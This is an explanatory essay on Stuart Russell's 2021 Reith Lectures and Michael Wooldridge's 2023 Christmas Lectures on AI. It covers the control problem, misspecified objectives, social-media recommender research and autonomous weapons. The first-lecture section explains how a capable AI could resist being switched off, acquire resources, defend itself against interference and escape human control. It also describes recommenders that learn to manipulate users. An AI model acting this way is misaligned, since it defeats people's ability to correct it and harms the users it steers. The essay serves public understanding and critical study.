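# Broadcast public lectures on artificial intelligence since the 2021 Reith Lectures

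## The two lecture series and the broadcasters behind them

In December 2021 the computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the BBC's Reith Lectures, a yearly series of radio talks by a prominent thinker, under the title *Living with Artificial Intelligence*. BBC Radio 4 broadcast the four lectures weekly from 1 to 22 December, at about 58 minutes each. Two years later Michael Wooldridge, also a professor of computer science, gave the Royal Institution Christmas Lectures, a televised science series for young people, under the title *The Truth about AI*. BBC Four showed the three programmes on 26, 27 and 28 December 2023, at about 59 minutes each. Across the two series, the BBC, a public-service broadcaster funded to inform and educate the public, broadcast nearly seven hours on artificial intelligence (AI). Russell argued that AI, as currently designed, could escape human control. Wooldridge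 spent more time explaining how the machines work and was more sceptical about the largest fears.

Several terms recur in both series. General-purpose AI is Russell's name for AI that can quickly learn to do well at the full range of tasks humans can do, usually called artificial general intelligence. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated a human expert at the board game Go in 2016, was not general-purpose AI because it could only play Go. According to *How dangerous is AI?* (2021), Prospect's review of the lectures, Russell told his audience in 2021 that the field had aimed at general-purpose AI from the beginning, but conceded that it was still a long way off.

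The control problem is the question of how people can keep power over machines more capable than themselves. It does not depend on the machines being hostile. The computer scientist Iyad Rahwan gave Prospect's reviewer a small-scale example: a machine told to sell more fertility treatment might encourage people to put off having children until they need it, and the people who built the system might never notice. Russell traces the problem to what he calls the standard model, the practice of building machines to achieve fixed objectives that people give them. If such a machine is capable enough, it could pose an existential risk, which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss includes futures in which people survive but no longer decide anything important.

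A large language model is an AI system trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. OpenAI released ChatGPT, which runs on one, in November 2022, eleven months after Russell's last broadcast and thirteen months before Wooldridge's first. The release changed what a lecturer could take for granted. In December 2021, Prospect's reviewer explained current AI to general readers using the examples of image recognition, machine translation and AlphaGo. Two years later, The Open University's *Watch this year's Royal Institution Christmas Lectures* put ChatGPT's audience at around 100 million users a month. Many of the children in Wooldridge's audience had probably held a conversation with a capable machine, which most of Russell's listeners probably never had.

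### The Reith Lectures

The BBC started the Reith Lectures in 1948 in honour of John Reith, its first director-general, who wanted broadcasting to inform and educate as well as entertain. The philosopher Bertrand Russell gave the first series. The BBC commissions the lectures and broadcasts them on Radio 4 and the World Service. Their official purpose is "to advance public understanding and debate about significant issues of contemporary interest". McCarty (2021) passed this statement on to fellow digital humanities scholars in *Russell on "Living with artificial intelligence"* on the day the first 2021 lecture was broadcast.

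The BBC recorded Russell's four Reith Lectures in the autumn of 2021, each in a different city before an audience that asked questions afterwards. The broadcaster Anita Anand chaired them. Russell gave the first, on how AI might transform the world, in London at the Alan Turing Institute, the AI research institute in the British Library. He gave the second, on warfare, at the Whitworth Hall in Manchester on 3 November, and the third, on work and the economy, in Edinburgh. The fourth, on human control over increasingly capable systems, was at the National Innovation Centre for Data in Newcastle, according to *Reith Lectures explore the impact of AI on our lives* (2021), a notice from UKRI, the national research funding agency.

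The BBC filled these halls with people who worked on AI or defence as well as curious members of the public. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose writing did much to bring the control problem to wide attention, sat in the London audience. In Manchester the questioners included an air commodore from the Ministry of Defence and the head of the AI laboratory at the government's defence research agency. The lecturer still did most of the talking. Scott timed everyone who spoke for *Reith, Russell, and the Robots*, a conference paper on the Manchester lecture, and found that Russell had 42 minutes and 41 seconds, just under 74 per cent of the broadcast, while the longest contribution from the floor lasted 1 minute and 42 seconds.

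The BBC can give a Reith lecturer that much of an hour to argue a case, as Russell did, because its rule, which Scott quotes, is one of "due" impartiality. The corporation adjusts the standard to the kind of programme and its audience's expectations, does not promise neutrality on every question, and undertakes to make clear when someone is voicing a personal view. Radio 4 also planned a companion series in which the science broadcasters Adam Rutherford and Hannah Fry would explore the lectures' themes.

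### The Christmas Lectures

The Christmas Lectures are much older and belong not to the BBC but to the Royal Institution, a scientific charity in London founded in 1799 to introduce new technologies to the public and teach science through lectures and demonstrations. It has held them since 1825, with a gap during the Second World War. Duncan explains in *200 years of the Christmas Lectures*, a history from the Royal Institution's heritage staff, that the institution's managers began the series for what they called a "juvenile auditory", at a time when almost nobody lectured on science to children. The physicist and chemist Michael Faraday was too busy to give the first course of 22 lectures, so John Millington, a professional lecturer, gave it. Publicity for the 2023 series was therefore not quite right to name Faraday as the founder. He gave his first course in 1827 and 19 in all. He cut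 the number of lectures to about six and made live demonstrations central to them, as they still are.

In 1936, the BBC showed a short preview of that year's Christmas Lectures, on ships, within weeks of starting its television service. Regular broadcasts began in 1966, when BBC Two, then under David Attenborough, commissioned a complete series, according to the Royal Institution's *Timeline of the CHRISTMAS LECTURES*. Commercial channels carried the lectures for most of the 2000s, and BBC Four has shown them since 2010. The Royal Institution, short of money, cut the series from five lectures to three that same year, so Wooldridge had fewer lectures than the scientists who had spoken on computing and robots before him.

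The lectures are aimed at 11 to 17-year-olds, though the organisers expect people of all ages to watch. In 2023 the theatre audience consisted entirely of schoolchildren, who took part in the demonstrations. The University of Oxford's *2023 Royal Institution Christmas Lectures* lists Wooldridge's three titles as "How to Build an Intelligent Machine", "My AI Life" and "The Future of AI: Dream or a Nightmare?". The titles move from how AI works to its everyday uses and finally its dangers, whereas Russell began by asking whether fears of AI are well founded.

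Several organisations worked on the programmes, and their accounts of who did what differ slightly. The Royal Institution's *The truth about Artificial Intelligence to be revealed in CHRISTMAS LECTURES* (2023) names the institution and Windfall Films, which have made the lectures together since 2000, as co-producers for BBC Four and BBC iPlayer. The Open University, a mainly distance-teaching university with a long BBC partnership, describes the three programmes as a co-production between itself and the BBC, its first for this series. Mike Richards, one of its computing academics, advised on the content. The technology company CGI also supported the programmes. None of these accounts suggests that a partner shaped what Wooldridge said about risk, but more organisations were involved than in the Reith Lectures, where the BBC chooses a speaker and the speaker writes a talk.

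### The lecturers

Stuart Russell is a British professor at the University of California, Berkeley. He took his doctorate in 1986 and is best known among computer scientists for *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook he wrote with Peter Norvig that universities around the world use. He also founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a Berkeley research group that works on the control problem, and set out his proposed answer in a book for general readers, *Human Compatible* (2019). The center's *Stuart Russell Chosen As 2021 BBC Reith Lecturer* (2021) says that he was the first computer scientist invited to give the lectures, and that he would use them to argue that the current approach to AI, which he had taught for decades, is wrong.

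By 2021 Russell had also campaigned for years against lethal autonomous weapons, which find, select and attack human targets without human supervision. He narrated and helped make *Slaughterbots* (2017), a short film in which swarms of tiny drones kill people their operators have singled out. His expertise on AI in general is not in dispute, but he spoke about warfare as an advocate and, as Scott points out, had no direct experience of working with the military.

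Michael Wooldridge's credentials are closer to the mainstream of the profession. He had worked in AI for more than thirty years, mostly on systems in which many programs interact, and ran Oxford's computer science department from 2014 to 2021. At the time of the lectures he was also director for AI at the Alan Turing Institute. According to a biography accompanying the recording of *The Truth about AI 3/3* (Wooldridge, 2023), he had been president of the main international conference on AI, edited the journal *Artificial Intelligence*, and held the Lovelace Medal, the leading British award in computing, and an American prize for teaching. Two of his nine books introduce AI to general readers, one in the illustrated Ladybird series.

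Before his lectures, Russell complained that AI was everywhere in the media while "the opportunities for in-depth explanation are few", and said he wanted to open a conversation in which every human being has a stake. Wooldridge said before his that he wanted viewers to be able to find their way confidently around a field he called the "most hyped" in science. The two aims are compatible, and Russell contributed to Wooldridge's third lecture.

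### Earlier lectures on thinking machines

Neither institution was new to the subject. Leon Bagrit, an industrialist who ran a large British automation company, gave the 1964 Reith Lectures on *The Age of Automation*. Wellens (1965), in a review of the same title for an education journal, described them as concerned entirely with non-technical matters such as politics, schooling and the way people live. The philosopher John Searle gave the 1984 series, *Minds, Brains and Science*. He was already famous for arguing that running a program is not the same as understanding. The test in his 1980 paper, *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, is to imagine that one's own mind works the way the program does. A person who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. The replies may look perfect to a reader outside, but the person inside understands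 none of them. The argument concerns what machines are and leaves open how much they might be able to do. The control problem depends on how much they can do, so one can agree with Searle completely and still share all of Russell's concerns.

Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at Reading University who believed that intelligent robots would take over the world, gave the Royal Institution's Christmas Lectures in 2000 under the title *Rise of the Robots*. Britain's largest society of AI researchers protested that "his opinions are so far removed from the majority view in AI" that he could not speak for the subject, according to Times Higher Education's *Cyber don shrugs off attack on credibility* (2000). The society also considered complaining to the advertising regulator about the Royal Institution's description of him as an AI expert. The Royal Institution counted 28 complaints, and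 its director of operations said a number of them looked very much alike. Part of the objection was to Warwick himself, whom the society called a self-publicist, and his prediction was cruder than Russell's conditional argument. Still, AI researchers in 2000 treated talk of machines taking over as a danger to the public's idea of science, and by 2021 Russell, a co-author of their standard textbook, was making a version of the case on Radio 4.

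Computing returned to the Christmas Lectures in 2008 with no such trouble. In *Hi-tech trek*, Bishop (2008) kept AI for the last of five lectures and presented it as a frontier where learning machines had made good progress with handwriting and web search.

### The surviving record

The BBC published recordings and full transcripts of Russell's lectures, and the Royal Institution has put all three of Wooldridge's online. These are records of broadcasts, though, and Scott fairly asks what the BBC may have cut from the Manchester evening before broadcasting it, and how it chose the audience and the questioners.

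Written responses are fewer and more scattered. Prospect's reviewer attended the first Reith Lecture, Scott analysed the second as a piece of persuasion, and McCarty was asking colleagues about the source of one of Russell's definitions within hours of the first broadcast. Evidence about the audience is scarcest. In its publicity, the Royal Institution claims 3 million views a year for the Christmas Lectures, but that figure covers the lectures in general and was published before anyone had seen Wooldridge's. View counts also don't measure what viewers learned.

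## Russell's first lecture: why a capable machine could escape control

Russell took the title of his first lecture, "The Biggest Event in Human History", from a newspaper article he wrote in 2014 with the physicist Stephen Hawking and two others. They warned that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. Russell spends most of the lecture explaining why it might be the last.

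Russell began with a short history of AI. According to the radio column in New Statesman (2021), it ran from Arthur Samuel's draughts program, which had learned to beat its creator by 1956, through a self-driving Mercedes on the autobahn in 1987, to the systems that now recognise speech and images. He also listed harms that AI already causes: racial and gender bias, disinformation, faked video and cybercrime. All of these can occur while people control the machines. Russell worried more about machines that do exactly what their designers built them to do.

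### Intelligence as the pursuit of objectives

Russell's argument starts from a definition of intelligence that he said AI borrowed from the 1950s. Under this definition, people are intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to get them what they want. AI then applied the same test to machines, which are intelligent to the extent that "their actions can be expected to achieve their ...", in McCarty's transcription. Perceiving, learning and even listening to lectures count as intelligent because they help us act successfully.

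Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, an essay that covers much of the same ground as the lecture, gives the idea a long pedigree. Aristotle held that we deliberate about means and take the end as given. In the seventeenth century Antoine Arnauld added uncertainty: one should weigh each possible outcome by how likely it is. Daniel Bernoulli replaced money with utility, the value an outcome has for the person concerned. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern then showed that anyone whose preferences are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximising expected utility. For each available action *a*, such an agent works out

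EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × U(*s*),

the utility U of every state *s* that might follow, multiplied by its probability and added up, and then takes the action with the highest total. The formula is silent about what U should be. Somebody has to supply it.

In the standard model, the designer supplies the objective. "We define the objectives and the machine does the rest," as Russell puts it in the essay. A route planner gets a destination and a quantity to minimise, such as driving time, and searches for the best route. A reinforcement learning system, which learns by trial and error, gets a numerical reward and settles on the behaviour that earns the most reward over time. Russell points out that other fields work this way too. Control theorists minimise costs, statisticians minimise expected losses, and economists maximise the welfare of groups.

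McCarty thought the definition excluded many kinds of intelligence that people treasure, and noted that Aristotle was writing specifically about practical wisdom. He suspected that the field had redefined humans in terms of how a machine works, and wrote that accepting this seemed to him a greater danger than any Russell had hinted at. His objection has some merit as a criticism of how human intelligence is defined, but it does little to weaken the argument about control, which only requires that engineers build machines that fit the definition, whether or not people do.

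It is harder to say how well the pattern fits the AI that most people now use. Engineers train a large language model towards a fixed objective, but a model that predicts text well is not obviously pursuing anything in the world. Companies then adjust it to produce answers that people rate highly and set it to work on tasks. Both steps reintroduce objectives, which somebody also has to specify. So the standard model describes how engineers train these systems better than it describes what, if anything, the finished systems pursue.

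### The King Midas problem

The standard model works very well when a designer can state the objective completely, as with winning at Go. Most things people want can't be stated completely, a difficulty Russell calls the King Midas problem in *Human Compatible*. Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, so his food and drink turned to gold too. Russell makes the same point in *If We Succeed* with a genie, saying that our third wish is always to undo the first two.

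Even a carefully worded objective can leave out things that matter. People care about a great many things, most of which they never mention because nobody has ever threatened them. An objective that omits some of these things in effect values them at zero, so a machine looking for the best plan will sacrifice any amount of them for a tiny gain in something the objective names. Russell asked his Reith audience to imagine a future climate summit, COP36, asking an AI system to deal with the acidity of the oceans. The delegates know about the pitfalls of narrow objectives and allow for them, but nobody thinks to mention oxygen. The machine finds a chemical reaction that does the job but uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere.

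A bad objective is more dangerous in a more capable machine. When a weak machine has one, it fails in small ways, somebody notices, and an engineer changes the objective. A stronger machine can consider plans that no person would think of, so the plan that scores best can be much further from anything people would accept. It may also be able to prevent the correction. A machine achieves nothing once it is switched off, so almost any objective, however harmless it sounds, gives it a reason to stay on. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, a paper on the same theme, Russell expects a sufficiently capable machine to acquire physical and computing resources and to defend itself against interference. It needs neither consciousness nor a fear of death to do this. In the lecture, he said that if we put the wrong objective into a superintelligent machine, "we create a conflict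 that we are bound to lose".

Russell connects this with Alan Turing, who told a society in Manchester in 1951 that thinking machines would soon "outstrip our feeble powers" and that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". (Prospect dates the words to 1950, and Russell's paper on control credits them to a BBC radio talk, but his later essay cites the Manchester lecture.) In the lines Russell quotes, Turing does not explain how the machines would take control. Russell believes Turing had in mind machines pursuing fixed objectives that conflict with human benefit. That may be so, but the lines fit equally well with the simpler idea that the more intelligent party usually ends up in charge. Russell also uses this idea, arguing that human intelligence gives us power over other species, so if we build something more intelligent, we face the problem of keeping power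 forever over entities more powerful than we are.

In the essay he calls loss of control "almost inevitable" under the standard model. That seems too strong. It assumes that the machine becomes able to resist correction before anyone discovers what is wrong with its objective, yet engineers routinely find and repair faulty objectives in weaker machines and could apply what they learn to stronger ones. Russell could fairly answer that these repairs may fail on a machine that can anticipate them. But that shows only that disaster is possible. Calling it almost inevitable also assumes that nobody changes the basic design in the meantime, and Russell gave the lectures to persuade people to change it. He did not present his own alternative, machines that are unsure what people want, until the fourth lecture. Others doubt an earlier step in the argument, including the psychologist Steven Pinker,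 who thinks a machine that brilliant would not make such a bad mistake.

### What success would be worth

Russell does not oppose general-purpose AI, and he spends some of the lecture on what it could do. His imagined software agents and robots could build bridges, improve crop yields, run an election, teach a child to read, or cook dinner for a hundred guests. He proposes using them to give everyone on Earth a standard of living that people in a rich country would regard as respectable, and he treats immortality and faster-than-light travel as science fiction.

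In the essay, Russell estimates that giving everyone a respectable living standard, taken as the 88th percentile in the United States, would require world output to rise nearly tenfold, from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. The extra $674 trillion a year, continuing indefinitely and discounted at 5 per cent a year, is worth 674 ÷ 0.05, or about $13,500 trillion today. If the technology were phased in over twenty years, the gain would still be worth about half that. The last tenfold increase, which Russell measures per person, took 190 years, from 1820 to 2010, and required railways, electricity, aircraft and computers, among other things. He supposes that the next could come without further revolutionary inventions, because general-purpose AI would do what people already know how to do, more cheaply and on a far larger scale.

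Russell's calculation starts with the living standard he would like everyone to have and works backwards to the income it requires, so it is not a forecast. He concedes that companies, elites or countries might hoard the technology, and that land and human attention would probably become relatively more expensive. The figure matters to his argument because it is far larger than what anyone currently spends on AI research, which is why he regards the momentum towards general-purpose AI as unstoppable. On this view, not building it is no longer an option, and the remaining question is how to design the machines.

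### How far off is it?

Russell reassured the London audience that "we are a long way from achieving general purpose AI," a line that The Herald, the Glasgow newspaper, quoted in its radio column. He added that it makes no sense to talk about a machine's IQ. In the essay, he explains that a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan at all, while the reverse is true of a chess program, so there will be no single moment when AI overtakes human intelligence.

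Russell qualified the reassurance with a story. On 11 September 1933 someone asked Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, whether people could unlock the energy of the atom within thirty years. Rutherford replied that anyone who looked for a source of power there was "talking moonshine". The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read this in *The Times* the next morning, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction set off by neutrons. Russell said the problem went "from impossible to essentially solved in less than 24 hours". He concluded that it is foolhardy to bet against human ingenuity when our future is at stake.

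"Essentially solved" overstates what Szilard had done. He had the principle of a chain reaction but did not know which element would sustain one. Physicists discovered uranium fission only at the end of 1938, and the first reactor ran in December 1942, more than nine years after his walk. The story is good evidence that experts cannot foresee a conceptual breakthrough, but much weaker evidence that a finished machine could appear suddenly, because people could prepare during an interval that long.

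Russell took the unpredictability seriously. In the essay he quotes John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, who said in 1977 that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project" and would take between five and 500 years. Russell thought this was still true in 2022. APC, a network of organisations working on internet policy, reported that he took a middle position in the lectures, holding that general-purpose AI is a long way off, that change could come much sooner than people expect, and that it would be prudent to think it through now. These claims are hard to refute because almost any date of arrival would be consistent with them. The advice to begin preparing doesn't depend on a date.

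Five years on, Russell's reassurance that general-purpose AI was "a long way" off has held up less well than his qualification. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents, programs that carry out whole tasks, real paid freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 per cent. This is not yet general-purpose AI by Russell's definition. The model still fell short on more than half of the projects, and the test covers only work that freelancers can deliver through a computer, which leaves out tasks such as providing dinner for a hundred people. But after a rise of that size in thirteen months, "a long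 way" is a poor description of the distance that remains.

Russell also misjudged the route AI would take. In the essay he called current language systems brittle and "often parrot-like", thought it overly optimistic to expect that more data and computing power would be enough, and predicted a swing back over the following decade towards systems built on logic and probability. He noted that many colleagues disagreed. The decade isn't over, but so far the strongest systems are still large neural networks, descendants of the language models he was describing. It is hard to identify a single breakthrough since 2021 comparable to Szilard's walk. Progress has looked more like a long series of improvements to technology already known when he spoke.

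### Social media as the present-day case

Russell's main example of a machine already pursuing the wrong objective was the recommender system, the software that decides which posts and videos a person sees on social media. Its usual objective is to maximise click-through, the chance that a user clicks on what it shows. Russell said the designers expected it to learn what people like and show them more of it.

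According to Russell, the algorithms instead learned how "to modify the state of [their] environment", as New Statesman quotes him, and their environment is the user's mind. A recommender wins more clicks when it can predict what a person will click on. It can predict better by learning more about the person or by making the person more predictable. "Users with more extreme preferences seemed to be more predictable," so a system rewarded for clicks would gain by moving people towards extremes, though nobody asked it to and the company might not have noticed. Russell said these algorithms have "more power over people's cognitive intake than any dictator in human history".

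Russell also stressed how simple social media recommender algorithms are. *Social media*, an article in the trade publication Computing about attempts to build better recommenders, quotes him as saying that they "don't even know that humans exist or have minds". Unlike the magic brooms in *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, he added, they cannot even protect themselves, but "fortunately they have corporations for that". The example supports his argument that if such crude algorithms can do so much harm with a badly chosen objective, a more sophisticated system would manipulate people far more effectively.

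Russell has stated the claim with varying confidence. In *Human Compatible* he counted the resurgence of fascism among the consequences, and potentially the end of the European Union and NATO. In the paper on control he still writes that the algorithms will learn to manipulate people, but says only that the effect "may be contributing to growing polarization and extremism". He cites an opinion article in the magazine *Wired*, listing himself as one of its three authors. CHAI's *Mark Nitzberg Publishes WIRED Article Advocating for an FDA for Algorithms* (2019), a notice from Russell's research centre, summarises the article as a call for a regulator that would put algorithms through something like clinical trials before companies released them. It is an odd citation for a causal claim, because a call for trials is not evidence of what they would find.

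At least one listener took a more modest claim from the lecture. The Church Times reviewer wrote in *Radio review* (2021) that the pursuit of clicks had produced a platform for communication that is "structurally antagonistic". That could be true without anyone's preferences changing. An account of research on feeds by Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, says that we "react to content that provokes or offends us" even though we look for content that matches our values. A feed that counts reactions will therefore show provocative content even to users whose preferences are stable. Both claims predict angry feeds, so the anger visible online doesn't tell us which is right.

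### Testing the claim about algorithms

Russell's mechanism works in simulation. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues, 2022) represents a user's preferences at time *t* as a list of numbers *u*ₜ and each item of content as a list *x*ₜ. The item's value to the user is the product *u*ₜ · *x*ₜ. A recommender that maximises the sum of these values over a long period can raise it by choosing items that suit the user, or by shifting *u*ₜ towards preferences that are easier to match. Ordinary measures of engagement do not distinguish the two, so a system could overwrite a person's preferences entirely and still score well, provided the person stayed engaged.

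They then ran different recommenders on the same simulated users. Reinforcement learning, which plans for the long run, drove preferences towards a single point. A short-sighted recommender that optimised only for the next choice had the same effect, but a weaker one. The team judged these shifts against how the users' preferences would have drifted under random recommendations. By this measure the reinforcement learner was 35 per cent worse than the short-sighted system, which was 40 per cent worse than a version that the researchers penalised for shifting preferences.

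The simulated users followed rules from an earlier theoretical model, so the result shows an incentive that would exist if people responded in that way. The paper states that the degree to which recommenders manipulate preferences in practice "has yet to be measured". Russell put his name to the paper a few months after telling Radio 4 listeners what the algorithms had learned.

A system trained only to get the next click has no incentive to give up a click today to make a user more predictable next month. Carroll and colleagues describe recommenders as traditionally short-sighted in this way, though training them for long-term results is a growing trend. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) describes a plausible way for manipulation to arise without planning. Engineers keep retraining and adjusting their systems, and if they keep the versions that earn the most, they may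 end up selecting for manipulation. The same paper explains that outsiders struggle to check whether this has happened because nearly all the popular platforms keep their recommenders secret, and because it is hard to establish that a user has shifted in a harmful direction.

Researchers have since found ways to experiment on feeds without the platforms' help. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, used a setting on X, formerly Twitter, that allowed users to choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned active American users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. The study was completed by 4,965 people. Among the roughly 1,200 who had been using the chronological feed, those moved to the algorithmic feed became more engaged with X than those who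 stayed put, and their views on policy and current events shifted in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people ordinarily differ from one another). For example, they became less favourable to Ukraine's president and more inclined to think the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable.

Taking people off the algorithm had no comparable effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to users following conservative activists the algorithm had shown them, and continuing to follow them after it was switched off. This is the best evidence for one part of Russell's claim, that an algorithm can change users in ways that outlast it. It also weakens some evidence that seemed to count against him. In a large study during the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds on Facebook and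 Instagram with chronological ones and detected no change in political attitudes. If an algorithm's effects persist, switching it off is a poor way to detect them.

The rest of the X experiment fits Russell's account less well. Neither switch affected partisanship or affective polarization (dislike of the other party's supporters), and users moved in one political direction, whereas his account suggests they would move towards extremes of several kinds. Several hundred participants ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts under each setting, and the researchers found that X's algorithm promoted conservative content and demoted posts from traditional news organisations. This suggests a simpler explanation than Russell's theory about predictability, which is that users became somewhat more conservative because they saw more conservative content. Gauthier and colleagues also note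 that earlier studies of Google's search engine and YouTube's recommendations found little evidence that these put people in filter bubbles, where they see only what they already agree with.

Polarization does change when researchers directly alter the content of a feed. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reordered the X feeds of 1,256 people for ten days during the 2024 American campaign. Participants who were shown fewer posts expressing partisan hostility and antidemocratic attitudes warmed to the opposing party by about two points on a 100-point scale, while those shown more cooled by a similar amount.

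A longer test came from Russell's own centre. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) recruited 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a desktop computer and randomly assigned each to the normal ranking or one of five alternatives for up to six months around the same election. Two of the alternatives moved constructive posts up the feed, and one of these also moved insults and outrage down. The others inserted posts that defied political stereotypes, posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats, or reliable news. Taking the five together, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100. That is a small effect, though the gap has widened by an average of only 0.6 points a year over recent decades. The team found no change in well-being, news knowledge or empathy for the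 other side, and participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

These results show that changing a feed can make people a little less hostile. They don't show that the ordinary feed made people hostile in the first place, because the researchers compared it with feeds they had designed to be better. If polarized users are the profitable ones, as Russell's mechanism implies, calmer feeds should reduce use on every platform. Daily use fell by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. This is only weak evidence about the mechanism, because minutes are an imperfect proxy for clicks and the extension did not cover people's phones.

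The evidence supports the modest claim. Stray and colleagues cite several studies in which sensational, moralising and hostile posts attracted more engagement, including a field experiment that showed the effect was causal for toxic content. The experiments on live feeds show that what people see can shift their attitudes slightly. The evidence does not support Russell's causal claim that the algorithms learned to change users *in order to* make them more predictable. Neither Stray's team nor Gauthier's tested whether users became easier to predict. Researchers could test this by checking whether a system gets better at predicting the same person's clicks after months on an algorithmic feed, compared with people on a chronological one, and allowing for the extra data it has on them by then. The platforms hold the records needed.

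Russell wanted the example of a feed that maximises clicks to show that a simple algorithm had learned on its own to manipulate people, but nobody has yet observed one doing this outside a simulation. The King Midas argument doesn't need that claim, because a feed that maximises clicks without accounting for civility already has an incomplete objective and does some harm by pursuing it.

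## Russell's lectures on weapons and on work

The machines in Russell's second and third lectures are much less capable than those he feared in the first. Neither a drone that picks its own targets nor a robot that empties warehouse shelves needs general-purpose AI, and by 2021 governments and economists were already arguing about both. Listeners who doubted that anyone would ever build a superintelligent machine could still take a view on whether to ban such drones, or on who should support the workers the robot replaces.

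The lecture on weapons also concerns a different kind of danger. Machines built on the standard model do harm because their designers left something out of the objective. An autonomous weapon that kills exactly the people its owner selected doesn't have this fault, and the danger comes from its owner.

### What counts as a lethal autonomous weapon

Russell mentioned drone swarms and self-driving tanks and submarines, but he was mainly concerned with weapons that choose and attack human targets on their own, according to the World Socialist Movement's short summary of the series, *Stuart Russell's 2021 Reith Lectures on 'Living with Artificial Intelligence'*. In *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, his spring 2022 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, he excludes remotely piloted drones, because the pilot chooses the targets, and antimissile systems, because they fire at missiles and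 not at people. He does not object to every military use of AI, and he thinks better detection of surprise attacks could be beneficial.

Russell compares the autonomy of these weapons to that of a chess program. After its programmers start it, the program soon reaches positions that nobody has seen before and decides which pieces to take. An autonomous weapon likewise chooses its targets from what its camera picks up after launch, which the person who launched it could not have known, and it needs no self-awareness or malice to do so.

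Not all governments use "autonomous" this way. Russell told the House of Lords' Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (2023) that Britain reserved the word for machines able to grasp a commander's higher-level intent, and called most of the others "automated". A British promise never to build autonomous weapons could therefore rule out only weapons that may never exist.

When Russell addressed a United Nations meeting in Geneva in 2015, campaigners for a ban were saying that such weapons could be ready within 20 to 30 years. His colleagues in robotics said 18 months at most. Russell agreed with the roboticists because all the components already existed, and somebody only had to put them together and add an explosive. Small quadcopters could fly through narrow windows in formation, the software in self-driving cars could track people and vehicles, robots could map the inside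 of a building, and game-playing programs could make tactical decisions.

A weapon is also allowed to fail far more often than a civilian machine. Russell told the Lords that a self-driving car needs "eight 9s of reliability", or 99.999999 per cent, whereas a weapon typically has one 9 at best. In the essay he considers 80 per cent adequate by military standards and suggests sending three weapons where one might fail. If the three fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 per cent. But weapons running the same software may well fail together. Russell told the Lords that an army could print patterns on its tanks that make a recognition program classify them as ostriches, and a pattern that fools one copy would probably fool all three.

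### Cheap weapons of mass destruction

Russell's main argument against these weapons is that one person can launch as many as they can afford, whereas an army can fly only as many piloted drones as it has pilots. He imagines a quadcopter smaller than a tin of shoe polish, carrying three grams of explosive, enough to kill at close range. He says a shipping container could hold a million of them. That figure is tight but not absurd, since a forty-foot container holds about 67 cubic metres, or 67 cubic centimetres per device, roughly the volume of the tin. He told the Lords that each might cost as little as a landmine, about £6, so a million might cost about £6 million.

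Russell regards a swarm of autonomous weapons as a weapon of mass destruction, and a more useful one than a nuclear bomb because its owner could select victims by age, sex or ethnicity and leave the city's buildings standing. A war could also grow from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing any obvious line. He expects the weapons to spread as small arms have, and estimates that around 100 million AK-47 rifles are outside government hands.

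Russell appealed to the self-interest of powerful states, which he thought would move them more than morality. He cited biological weapons as a precedent. In 1966 American biologists and chemists warned President Lyndon Johnson that these weapons, once perfected, would be cheap and widespread. In 1969 Richard Nixon renounced them because he had become convinced they would make the United States less secure.

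The £6 price is a guess. A quadcopter that small could not fly far, so somebody would have to bring the container close to its victims. But the argument still holds if the real price is many times higher. At £600 each, a small armed group with £6 million could buy ten thousand, and it would not have to train pilots to fly them.

Russell had already put the scenario on film in *Slaughterbots*, which he made in 2017 with a digital effects company and money from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced technology. In one storyline, the head of an arms manufacturer demonstrates the tiny quadcopter to an audience. In the other, unknown attackers use it against the US Congress and against university students in several countries. The film premiered at the Geneva talks that November, and millions of people watched it online. Many of Russell's AI colleagues thought the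 sales pitch was real. The Russian ambassador angrily asked why the meeting was discussing science fiction, saying such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years. According to the essay, a Turkish company had unveiled its Kargu attack drone earlier the same year. The current model is the size of a dinner plate and carries three pounds of explosive, which makes it much larger than the weapon in the film.

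The film had its critics. CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018) is part of an exchange between Russell's side and an analyst at a Washington defence think tank, who wanted engineers, lawyers and soldiers in the discussion as well as AI researchers. Scott thought the film owed more to the television series *Black Mirror* than to reasoned analysis. He also complained that the lecture would leave listeners thinking autonomous weapons are the only military use of AI that matters, when armies are more likely to use it for driverless resupply, predicting repairs and helping commanders sift through data. His complaint is fair, because the lecture was billed as covering AI in warfare.

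Scott's other objection is that a ban on research would stop people from working out how to defend against these weapons. This objection is weaker against the ban Russell described to the Lords, which would apply to the physical weapons. Russell thought trying to contain the software was probably futile.

### Would they spare civilians?

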